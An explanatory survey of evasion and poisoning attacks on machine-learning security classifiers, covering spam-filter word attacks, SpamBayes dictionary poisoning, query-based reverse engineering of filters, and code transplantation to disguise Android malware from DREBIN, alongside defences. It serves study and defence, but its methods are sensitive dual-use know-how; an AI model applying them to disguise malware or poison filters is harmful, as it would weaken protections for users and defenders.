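# Evasion and Poisoning of Machine-Learning Security Classifiers

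## What are security classifiers and how can they be attacked?

A security classifier is a trained model that labels an object or event as malicious or benign, or gives it a score. Antivirus products use these classifiers on programs, mail providers on messages, and banks on logins and payments. The classifiers supplement older detection rules, which recognise known malware well but tend to miss new variants.

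Malware authors and spammers have two main ways to attack a classifier. *Evasion* means changing a malicious object so that a trained classifier classifies it as benign. *Poisoning* means corrupting the data a classifier learns from. Both began in security. According to the US standards institute, NIST (2025), evasion was demonstrated against spam filters in 2004, and the first poisoning attacks, in 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. Similar attacks on image-recognising neural networks came years later and made the subject famous.

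### One file's path through a detector

When an employee tries to open a Windows program received by email, security software usually checks it in stages. It first compares the file with blocklists and signatures of known malware. If these checks are inconclusive, a classifier assesses the file's contents. If the file still looks acceptable, the program runs, and another classifier monitors its behavior. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from vendors' public documentation because the products are proprietary.

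The classifier that judges a file's contents needs numbers as input, so the software first extracts features from the file. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and a feature extractor that turns a Windows program into a list of 2,568 numbers. Some of these count how often each byte value occurs. Others record the file's size, the fields of its headers, the details of its digital signature, and whether it contains any of 76 telltale strings or string patterns. Another 88 track errors and warnings from parsing the file, because malware compressed or modified after compilation often does not parse properly. Researchers call the set of all such lists the *feature space*, and the set of real programs, emails or packets the *problem space*.

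The model then computes a score from the list. Joyce and colleagues used LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. If the score reaches a threshold that the vendor chooses, the product labels the file malicious and blocks or quarantines it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed malware.

Training requires files with known labels, and nobody can inspect millions of programs by hand. Joyce and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. The delay gives the products time to add detection for new malware. They discarded the files in between, which is reasonable for getting clean labels but removes many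 of the hard cases. Among the programs that Kaya and colleagues used to test detection on real computers, 27.7% were flagged by at least one product but fewer than 20.

As new labelled files arrive, the vendor retrains the model and ships an update. The employee's attachment may end up in the next training set, which would give whoever wrote the attachment some influence over the next model.

### Static and dynamic analysis

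*Static analysis* examines a program's contents without running it, which makes it fast and safe. However, the program's author can scramble or compress the contents without changing what the program does. *Dynamic analysis* examines the program's behaviour when run, such as the files it creates, the registry keys it sets and the processes it starts. Researchers usually record this behaviour in a sandbox, which is an isolated environment. Much malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing malicious if it finds them.

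Sandbox results can greatly overstate how well a classifier detects malware on real computers. Kaya and colleagues tested three published designs that detect about 95% of malware in sandbox recordings at a false positive rate (the share of benign objects wrongly flagged as malicious) of 1%. On recordings from real customers' computers, the best design detected about 17%. Training on recordings from real computers raised that to about 49%.

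Part of the gap arises because a behavioural classifier receives only the programs that got past earlier checks. When the researchers adjusted the sandbox test to resemble that harder mix, detection fell from 95% to about 60%. Another part arises because malware that does little in a sandbox leaves a very short record, so the models learned to treat short records as suspicious, a pattern absent from real computers. The recordings from real computers date from 2018 and cover only about 900 malicious programs, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current products. The effect of earlier filtering should apply to any detector that runs after other checks.

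### Why false positives limit every detector

When malware is rare, more than half of a detector's alarms can be false even if its error rates seem excellent. For example, if 0.1% of 1,000,000 files are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1% raises 950 true alarms on the 1,000 malicious files and 999 false ones on the 999,000 benign files.

Lowering the threshold makes this much worse. At most 50 more malicious files remain to be found, and if the false positive rate rises to 1%, the false alarms rise to 9,990. Even with perfect detection, only one alarm in eleven would then be real. In general, if a share $p$ of objects is malicious, the detection rate is $d$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

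$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

When $p$ is tiny, $f$ dominates the result and $d$ hardly matters.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument for a hypothetical network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react to the alarms. The inputs were rough guesses, but the conclusion holds even if they change a lot.

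False alarms still limit detection in current work. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's logs and measured the share of attacks each method found when limited to ten false alarms a day. Simple signatures found none under that limit, though they found 73% when allowed 4,640 false alarms a day. The best method, which combined weak signals about linked people, devices and services, found 71% under the ten-alarm limit. Real companies should expect lower detection rates because the simulation recorded every event and identity perfectly.

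Because the defender has to set the threshold high, an attacker only needs to make malware score below it, even if the malware still looks suspicious. Published detection rates also often overstate how much malware a detector would catch at the threshold used in practice. Joyce and colleagues' main model caught 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, but they say many uses need a rate below 0.1%.

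### Kinds of attack

Most machine-learning methods assume that the data a model receives in use will resemble its training data. An attacker can break this assumption by changing the data the model receives in use (evasion) or the data it trains on (poisoning). *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks along three axes that researchers still use.

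| Axis | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker affects the training data | A spammer sends harmless messages built from the words of a planned advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept those words |
| Influence | Exploratory: the attacker exploits the model's existing errors | A spammer replaces typical spam words with rarer synonyms |
| Violation | Integrity: malicious objects get through | A virus passes the scanner and takes control of the computer |
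| Violation | Availability: the detector blocks benign objects | A merchant tricks a detector into treating visits to a competitor's shop as intrusions |
| Specificity | Targeted: the attacker cares about one particular object | An attacker guesses the wording of one business email and sends spam full of those words, so that the filter blocks that email |
| Specificity | Indiscriminate: any of a broad class will do | An attacker sends spam containing a whole dictionary, so that the filter starts blocking ordinary mail |

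The axes are independent, which gives eight combinations. Evasion is an exploratory attack on integrity. Poisoning is a causative attack and can target either integrity or availability. Attacks on availability can also let spam through, because, as Barreno and colleagues point out, a user who loses enough legitimate mail will probably switch the filter off.

### What the attacker knows

In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can compute how a small change in each input number affects the score, and so pick the most useful changes directly. Real attackers seldom have this much information, but NIST recommends studying the case because it shows how a system holds up against the worst possible opponent.

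In a *black-box* attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include the score, the attacker can change a file slightly, submit it again, keep the change if the score fell, and repeat. In a *label-only* attack, the attacker sees only the verdict, which gives no sign of progress until it flips. One family of methods therefore works along the boundary between the two verdicts, testing small random changes and keeping those that preserve the desired verdict. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand scans on the attacker's own copy of an antivirus product attract no attention, but a thousand near-identical emails to one company might.

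An *oracle* is anything that reveals to an attacker how a detector judges a sample. Public scanning services are one example. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to such tools. Oracles can also be accidental. Spam filter operators suppress bounce messages and the automatic loading of remote images partly because both can reveal to a spammer that a message got through.

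An attacker with little or no access to an oracle can build a *surrogate*, a stand-in model trained on similar data or on the target's answers to a few queries. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and then tries the result on the real target. If it works there too, the attack *transfers*. Attacks can transfer because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between the classes. Research that NIST summarises found that success depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as the usual route for black-box attacks on malware detectors. In intermediate, *grey-box* cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the target, for example knowing which features the detector uses but not its parameters.

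### Concept drift

A classifier can also get worse without anyone attacking it. *Concept drift* is change over time in benign or malicious data that makes a trained model less accurate. New malware families appear, old ones die out, and legitimate software changes.

The damage can be easy to overlook. Canale trained a model on three months of a dated malware collection and tested it on the following eleven months. The model's ability to rank malicious files above benign ones barely changed, but the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1% gave 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. In the example of a million files, 0.62% means about 6,200 false alarms instead of 999. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's total, and the model caught 70–96% of it, compared with 97–99% for familiar families.

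Retraining helps a lot. In Canale's test, monthly retraining kept detection between 96% and 99.5%. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared three policies over 400 experiments. Retraining only when a statistical test detected drift was far more accurate than never retraining, but slightly less accurate than retraining on a fixed schedule. The main burden is the time experts spend labelling new samples.

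Drift and evasion overlap in practice. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) counts deliberate obfuscation among the causes of drift, and thousands of malware authors evading detectors will certainly change what malware looks like. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) offers a useful way to separate the two, based on whether the change depends on the defender's model. When it doesn't, the new samples form a stable population, so the defender can collect some and learn to detect them. An attacker who is responding to the model can look at the retrained version and adapt again.

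Joyce and colleagues tested their classifier on malware from 75 new families and, separately, on 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal had initially missed. On a measure of how reliable the alarms are across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 on the new families and 0.57 on the missed files. The second score was lower even though malware was about twice as common in that test, which should have made a high score easier to get. Many of the missed files dated from the training period, so age alone cannot explain the gap. Nobody knows how many of them were deliberately designed to evade detectors, so the results do not show how much of the gap is due to evasion.

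### How these attackers differ from those in image research

Much of the theory of evasion comes from image recognition. In the standard example, a researcher adds faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a neural network classifies it as a gibbon, although people see no difference. In this setting, the attacker starts with a given picture and may make only imperceptible changes.

Gilmer and colleagues argued that this rule rarely matches a real security problem. A malware author can start from any program and change it as visibly as they like, because no human compares the bytes of the two versions. The altered program only has to do its intended harm. Even when people do see the changes, they may tolerate them. Viewers of a pirated boxing match, for example, accept heavy cropping, which pirates use to get past automatic copyright checks. A spammer has somewhat less freedom, because a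 badly garbled advertisement sells less.

Malware is harder to alter than a picture because changing a program's bytes may stop it from running. This constraint rules out many attacks that appear to work in theory. A guarantee that a classifier withstands tiny changes to its input therefore has little relevance to malware, where an attacker can append megabytes of harmless data but may be unable to change one particular instruction.

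## How did spammers and spam filters adapt to each other?

Many of the spam filters of the early 2000s were naive Bayes classifiers, which add up a weight for each word in a message. In simplified form, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legitimate})}+\sum_{w}\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{spam})}{P(w\mid\text{legitimate})}$$

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam. The sum runs over the words $w$ in the message. With natural logarithms, a word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds about 2.3 to the score, and a word ten times as common in legitimate mail subtracts about 2.3. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

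The method is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within each class. The assumption is false, since "mortgage" and "refinance" often appear together, but it reduces training to counting. It also means that a word typical of legitimate mail lowers the spam score wherever it appears, even in a block of gibberish below the advertisement.

### Misspellings and pictures

In *So Far, So Good*, Paul Graham (2003), an early advocate of these filters, wrote that spammers could lower the total only by using fewer suspicious words or adding more innocent ones. Spammers tried to use fewer suspicious words by misspelling them, which backfired because legitimate mail almost never contains "V1agra". In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, or odds of about 65 to 1 and 5,000 to 1. The gap would be smaller for most people, because Graham received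 a lot of legitimate mail about spam. Still, a misspelling helps the spammer only until the filter has trained on it.

John Graham-Cumming (2004), in *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, analysed 28 million spam messages from July 2003 to April 2004 and found tricks in 80% of them. A popular trick was to hide innocent words in white text on a white background. The share of spam without tricks was rising, and Graham-Cumming thought this was because some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot. The others may have been using more tricks. According to conference notes published by Apache (2004), a Microsoft researcher found that the average number of tricks per message in Hotmail's spam had risen from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year.

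Spammers also put their text into pictures, which left the filter no words to count. Such messages rose from 1% of spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later, according to figures from the security company IronPort cited in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). Filter developers responded with text-recognition software. For example, *Spam filtering based on the analysis of text information embedded into images* (Fumera and Roli, 2006) passed the recovered text to an ordinary text classifier. Spammers then drew random lines across the letters, cut pictures into pieces that the mail program reassembled, and spread the text over several frames of an animation so that no single frame was readable. A plug-in for SpamAssassin, a free filter, handled the animations by merging the frames before extracting the text.

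Filters could also catch many of these messages without reading them, by checking the picture's colour palette, its compression ratio or whether it was animated. Some spammers tried fonts that software could hardly read, but people struggled with them too, and the trick died out.

### Which innocent words work?

People at the time often called adding innocent words to spam "Bayesian poisoning", although it is evasion unless the filter later trains on the message. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two tests from 2004 on POPFile, a personal filter. In the first, adding random words to a short spam message got only 0.04% of the altered copies delivered. The second test gave the attacker feedback. Graham-Cumming sent one user 10,000 messages with different random words, each with a remote image that revealed whether the user had opened it. Another classifier, trained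 on the results, identified a small set of words that could get spam through. Blocking remote images defeats this attack.

The words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which only some people's filters would treat as innocent. In the mailing-list thread *spam classification breaker*, the programmer Tim Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference there. A spammer would have to discover such words separately for every recipient, which takes far more work than sending one message to millions. Graham-Cumming replied in the same thread that a spammer could also collect words from a person's public writing. Of the uncommon words found near his address online, the filter treated about 40% as purely innocent, though this method worked less well than the test messages. Peters had occasionally seen spam disguised as a reply to the recipient's public post, with the original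 text included. Such spam would get past almost any personal filter, but it would annoy the recipient too much to sell anything.

Other filters were easier to fool. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added words to a short spam message and tested 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 50 common English words added, SpamBayes, another free filter, classified 984 versions as unsure. With 100, it accepted 943 as legitimate. CRM114, which also looks at sequences of words, caught every version. The test used only one original message, and critics objected that its headers, which filters rely on heavily, were unusually sparse.

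Users also disagreed about whether adding innocent words got spam past filters. Valin (2004), in *Some samples that fool spambayes*, posted real spam that always got past SpamBayes because of the innocent words at the end. Montanaro (2004), in *Spammers Attempts to Circumvent Baynesian Filter*, replied to a similar complaint that he had no such trouble and asked whether the user had trained the filter properly.

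A much larger study tested filters shared by many users, whose innocent words are easier to guess. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by volunteers to train a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both filters add up word weights, but training a maximum entropy filter chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. They then calculated how many words spammers would need to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

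| How the attacker chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages sent to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Backfires | Backfires | None |
| Words common in English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 | None |
| Words common in English but rare in spam, from the best word source | 112 | 149 | None |
| First innocent words found by testing | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
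| Best innocent words found by testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random words to spam backfired because so much spam already contained them that filters treated the average dictionary word as slight evidence of spam. To find better words, the simulated attacker started with a legitimate message and a spam message and changed one word at a time until the filter classified the result differently. This gave the attacker a message that the filter only barely classified as spam. The attacker could then identify a word as innocent if adding it made the filter classify the message as legitimate.

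The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it gave some words very large weights, which helped attackers who could find those words. Both filters had a false positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for real use, although inconsistent labels account for some of it. Lowering the rate to 5% made the filters even easier to fool, because it raised the threshold and attackers needed fewer words to bring a message below it.

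Before retraining, the attacks found by testing cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and 99.9%. After the researchers retrained the filters on examples of these attacks, the attacks cut it by at most 0.15%. But the simulated spammers kept using their old word lists. Lowd and Meek assumed, "and hope[d]", that a filter could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

### Learning a filter's weaknesses through queries

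A spammer doesn't need to know every weight in a filter, only a cheap way past it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned this into a mathematical problem called adversarial classifier reverse engineering. The attacker has one object that the classifier calls malicious and one that it calls benign, and can ask for the verdict on any other. If $x^a$ is the object the attacker would ideally send, the cost of sending $x$ instead is

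$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

where $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement, for instance, should cost more than removing most other words. The task is to find the cheapest object that the classifier calls benign, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

If the classifier is linear (a weighted sum with a threshold) and its features can take any value, the attacker can find an evasion whose cost is as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker varies one feature at a time until the verdict flips, which reveals the relative weights. The lowest-cost attack then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

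Words are harder, because each is either present or absent and the attacker cannot adjust it gradually. Deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Even so, if all changes count equally, an attacker can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from the benign message and repeatedly undoes a change or replaces two changes with one, provided the verdict stays benign. It cannot stop above twice the minimum, because if a solution with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would do more than the two least useful current changes combined, and the method could still make a replacement.

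In tests on Hotmail data, the typical result was much better than this guarantee. With a list of 23,000 words, the median attack changed 23 words to pass the naive Bayes filter and 10 to pass the maximum entropy filter, and no attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a starting point on the boundary.

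The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy, though a list of 1,000 common words reduced these to about 25,000 and 10,000. Whether that many queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. In their study of innocent words, Lowd and Meek thought it would be reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

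### Poisoning SpamBayes

Frequent retraining also gives spammers a way to attack a filter, because their messages become training data. In his 2006 article, Graham-Cumming targeted a filter that trained on its own classifications. He tried to dilute what it had learned about spam by sending messages that each contained one made-up word. He needed 341,700 such messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through.

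Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found a more efficient attack with the opposite aim. They made SpamBayes block legitimate mail, so that users would switch it off or miss a particular message. SpamBayes gives each word (or other token, such as a piece of a header) the raw score

$$P_S(w)=\frac{s}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain $w$, and $h$ is the share of legitimate messages that do. A score near 0 suggests legitimate mail and a score near 1 suggests spam.

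Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word occurs in 5 spam and 50 legitimate ones. Then $s$ is 0.001 and $h$ is 0.01, so the score is about 0.09. The attacker now sends 101 spam messages containing the word, and the user correctly labels them as spam. The word now occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, which raises $s$ to about 0.0208 and gives

$$\frac{0.0208}{0.0208+0.01}\approx0.68$$

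A word that used to lower a message's spam score now raises it. The effect is greatest for rarer words. If the word had been ten times as common in both spam and legitimate mail, its score would have risen only from 0.09 to 0.23. SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a preset value, but this has little effect on a word that already occurs in dozens of messages.

The dictionary attack does this to a whole vocabulary at once. Nelson and colleagues filled each attack message with either 98,568 dictionary words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an online discussion system. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

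The figure of 1% understates the size of the attack because the messages were enormous. With the Usenet list, 204 attack messages contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and with the dictionary they contained 7 times as many. With 101 messages, the ratio would be about half that, or more than three to one. Limiting the size of training messages would have made the attack much harder.

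The focused attack aims to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, so it needs far fewer words, only those likely to appear in that message. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in each target message, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32%. They tested only 20 target messages, so these percentages are rough.

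Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much a message would harm the filter before adding it to the training data. It trains a small filter with and without the message and compares the results on other mail whose labels are known. Adding a dictionary-attack message made the filter correctly classify an average of at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages in a 50-message test set, while ordinary spam reduced the number by at most 4.4. A cutoff between the two caught every attack message and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The defence failed against focused attacks because they target a message that has not arrived yet, so they may have no visible effect on existing mail.

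Readers of the SpamBayes mailing list did not treat the attack as urgent. Justin Mason had helped write a 2004 report on a similar attack and had not seen spammers use it in the four years since (*interesting paper*, 2008). Mason still thought the defence might be worth adding and suggested limiting the number of tokens learned from each message. Van Gasse reported already doing something similar by intuition when training a filter by hand (*interesting paper*, 2008).

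### Attempts to skew Gmail's filter

Spammers also attacked Gmail's training data. According to Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, some of the most advanced groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping the classifier would learn to accept them. Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, did not reveal how much damage they did.

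The recommended countermeasures limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data. Before releasing a new classifier, the operator should also compare its results with the old one's on the same traffic and check that it correctly classifies a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages. Unlike Reject On Negative Impact, these checks don't require testing every message separately.

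Gmail also combined several systems, including a linear classifier, a neural network and a system that tracked senders' reputations. An attacker who found words that got past one system still had to get past the others.

In 2003, Graham thought that rewriting an advertisement in less suspicious language was the only trick likely to succeed, but that it took too much work for most spammers and that automating it "would take AI". Spammers can now use a language model to produce thousands of differently worded versions with little effort, which makes individual words weaker evidence of spam. But rewording alone doesn't improve a sender's reputation or disguise a link that other users have already reported, and Graham expected links to be the hardest part of a spam message to change.

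## Why is fooling the model not the same as building a working attack?

A spam filter's features are words, so a spammer who knows which innocent words would fool it can type them into a real email. Programs are harder to alter this way because a malware classifier's features describe code, headers and permissions that depend on one another. An attacker may know exactly which feature values to change but have no way to change them without breaking the program.

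Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, give a general mathematical account of this gap and test it on Android malware. The account extends a 2020 conference paper by several of the same researchers.

### From programs to numbers and back

Let $z$ be a real object, such as an Android app. The *feature mapping* $\varphi$ is the procedure that turns it into a list of numbers, $x=\varphi(z)$. The classifier computes a score $h(x)$ and flags the app if the score is above 0. A *feature-space attack* ignores the app and works only on the list, looking for the change $\delta$ that lowers the score most:

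$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta\in\Omega}\,h(x+\delta)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example additions only, or changes to at most 50 features. The attack succeeds if $h(x+\delta^*)<0$. If the classifier is linear, the attacker changes the features whose weights help most. If it is a neural network, the attacker can follow the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each feature.

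To use the result, the attacker needs a real app whose feature list is $x+\delta^*$. Finding one is the *inverse feature-mapping problem*. It is easy for photographs, because the attacker can set each pixel independently. For programs, the feature mapping usually has no inverse. It also isn't differentiable, so the attacker can't use the gradient to choose which instruction to edit.

Sometimes no file can match the list of features that fools the model. For a Windows program, an attack might produce byte counts that add up to more than the file's size. In other cases, a matching program exists but is useless to the attacker. Removing an app's permission to send text messages may lower its malware score, but malware that makes money by texting premium numbers no longer works without that permission. Unrealistic feature lists can also mislead defenders. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger,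 2022) found that retraining Android classifiers on feature-space attacks gave them little or no protection against real modified apps.

### Four constraints on a real attack

A *problem-space attack* changes the object $z$ itself, through a sequence of edits $T$ that produces $T(z)$. The 2020 paper set four constraints on such attacks.

The attacker can only make edits that are possible in practice, called *available transformations*. In a compiled program, for example, deleting an instruction from the middle is much riskier than appending bytes to the end, because other instructions may refer to positions in the code.

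The edits must also *preserve semantics*, so that the malware still does its job. The framework defines this as the original and modified programs giving the same results on a set of tests. For instance, if the malware contacts a server, the attacker could run both versions in a sandbox and compare their network connections.

*Plausibility* means the result should look like a real object to a person who examines it. An analyst might become suspicious of an app that makes dozens of system calls and never uses their results.

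Finally, *robustness to preprocessing* requires the edits to survive any cleaning the defender does before classification. For example, if an attacker pads a program with code that can never run, a standard program-analysis tool may remove this dead code and restore the original features. Cortellazzi and colleagues' 2025 version replaces this constraint with "absent artifacts", meaning that the edits should leave no telltale traces.

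If $\Gamma$ stands for all four constraints, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{T}\;h(\varphi(T(z)))\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(z)\models\Gamma$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". The attacker now searches over edits to a program, and the feature list is only a by-product.

In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) treat only two of the four constraints as strict requirements, that edits be practical and that they preserve behaviour. They are less strict about plausibility and robustness to preprocessing. They argue that no machine-learning malware detector performs the proposed cleaning, and that unreachable code is hard to find reliably. They also point out that nobody had tested whether the apps from the 2020 attack looked normal to human analysts. Their objection to plausibility seems right for bulk scanning, where no person looks at most files. Their objection to preprocessing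 depends on what defenders do now, and a vendor could add a cleaning step in the next update.

### Side-effect features

Suppose a linear detector flags scores above 0, and a malicious app scores 1.2. The attacker finds three features to add, with weights of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.4. On paper, the new score is

$$1.2-0.5-0.4-0.4=-0.1$$

and the app escapes. But the attacker can't add a feature such as a system call in isolation. The call needs valid inputs, the code that prepares them, and perhaps a whole class from another program. If this supporting code has features of its own that add 0.3 to the score, the real app scores 0.2 and the detector catches it.

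Researchers call these extra changes *side-effect features* and write them as $\eta$, so that the real app has the feature list

$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta$$

Side effects can also help the attacker, because the supporting code may look benign. The attacker can aim well below the threshold to leave room for side effects that raise the score. In the example, one more feature with a weight of −0.4 and no side effects would bring the real score down to −0.2. But if the feature-space attack has already reached the lowest score its constraints allow, side effects can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

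The 2020 paper argued that attackers generally can't calculate side effects in advance for software. Scano and colleagues showed that for DREBIN, a well-known Android malware classifier, they often can. Many of DREBIN's features are simply names or addresses that appear in the app, so text matching is enough to work out which features each edit adds or removes. The researchers record this in a matrix $E$ with one row per feature and one column per edit. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 otherwise. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the net effect of each edit on the score is then its entry in

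$$w^{\top}E$$

apart from corrections when two edits add the same feature. In Scano and colleagues' small example, the most tempting edit hides a feature with a large weight, but it also adds another feature that cancels the gain. A less impressive edit lowers the score by 0.5. An attacker who looked only at the weights would choose the useless edit.

### When does a working attack exist?

The first of the framework's two theorems is that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. Any modified program that evades the classifier has a feature list that solves the feature-space problem, provided that $\Omega$ permits every change that real edits could cause. A defender who proved that no such list exists would therefore rule out every real attack too.

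Under the second theorem, a real attack is certain to exist if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker knows valid edits that can produce any permitted change exactly, without side effects. Images nearly meet this condition. Software rarely does, but an attacker may be able to control some of its features this precisely and then search only those. Adding a permission request to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares what the app needs, is one of the cleaner edits because it adds no code.

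An attack can succeed without meeting the sufficient condition as long as the score stays below the threshold, either because the side effects are small or because they happen to favor the attacker.

### Searching for the right edits

In a *gradient-driven* search, the attacker uses the model's weights or gradients to decide which feature changes would help, then looks for real edits that produce them. This takes few trials, but it requires knowledge of the model or a good surrogate, and the edits can have side effects that make the attack fail.

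A *problem-driven* search starts from the object and modifies it by trial and error, as black-box attacks typically do. Genetic algorithms, for example, keep a population of modified programs, combine the successful ones and mutate the results. The score is measured on the modified program itself, so it includes every side effect and the attacker doesn't have to predict any. But the attacker must build a real program for each trial and needs an oracle that can score every one. Some attacks combine the methods, for example by using gradients to shortlist edits and queries to choose among them.

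### Transplanting code into Android malware

The 2020 paper tested a gradient-driven attack on DREBIN, which records whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses, components and other items. A linear support vector machine then classifies the app from these yes-or-no features, using weights chosen to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin. The researchers also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the size of each weight so that no single feature counts for much. An attacker should therefore have to change more features.

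The researchers collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious, and used about a third for testing. They split the apps at random instead of by date so that concept drift wouldn't affect the results. Hardening reduced detection even before the attack. DREBIN detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps, while Sec-SVM, the hardened classifier, detected only 4,108.

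The simulated attacker had full knowledge of both models and disguised malware by transplanting code from benign apps. The researchers extracted the code that produced features typical of benign apps, along with its dependencies. They put each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discarded it if it made the app look more malicious overall. Then they chose pieces for each malicious app, starting with the most helpful, until the predicted score was low enough.

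The transplanted code sat behind a condition that was always false, so it never ran. To keep analysis tools from detecting this dead code, the researchers built the condition from random logic puzzles that almost certainly have no solution but are hard to analyse. Early trials had added a suspicious number of permissions, so the researchers also limited each piece of code to one new permission and excluded permissions that Android classes as dangerous.

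One attack stopped as soon as the score fell below the threshold, while a high-confidence attack continued until the score was typical of benign apps.

| Target and attack | Transplants without tool errors | Evasion among these apps |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, just below the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN, high confidence | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, just below the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM, high confidence | 73.3% | 100% |

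The headline success rate of 100% leaves out apps on which the transplantation software failed. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 73–90%. The researchers blamed the failures on bugs in FlowDroid, the program-analysis tool they used, so better software would probably succeed more often. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000.

In their extended study, Cortellazzi and colleagues used 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again evaded both classifiers, taking a few minutes per app on average. They also examined adversarial training as a defence. They concluded that "adversarial-malware as a service" is a realistic threat because the process can generate thousands of modified apps automatically. However, the attack only targets static analysis. The transplanted code never runs, so it does not disguise an app's behaviour from a dynamic detector.

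### Did the modified apps still work?

Scano and colleagues, who developed a rival Android attack, tested the 2020 paper's code on 100 malicious apps. At first the code built only four modified apps against DREBIN and none against Sec-SVM, even after they contacted its developers and tried several versions of the required tools. They traced the problem to an incompatibility between the always-false condition and the transplantation software. After they fixed it, every app evaded detection, but none of the 50 they ran worked, because FlowDroid had added faulty copies of Android's own classes, which failed to load on the phone.

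A second fix removed those classes, and all 50 apps ran. But only 32 still made all the monitored system calls the originals had made, according to the results table, or 38 according to the text. The 2020 paper had assumed that code that never runs can't change an app's behaviour. Scano and colleagues suspect that the added conditions themselves interfered.

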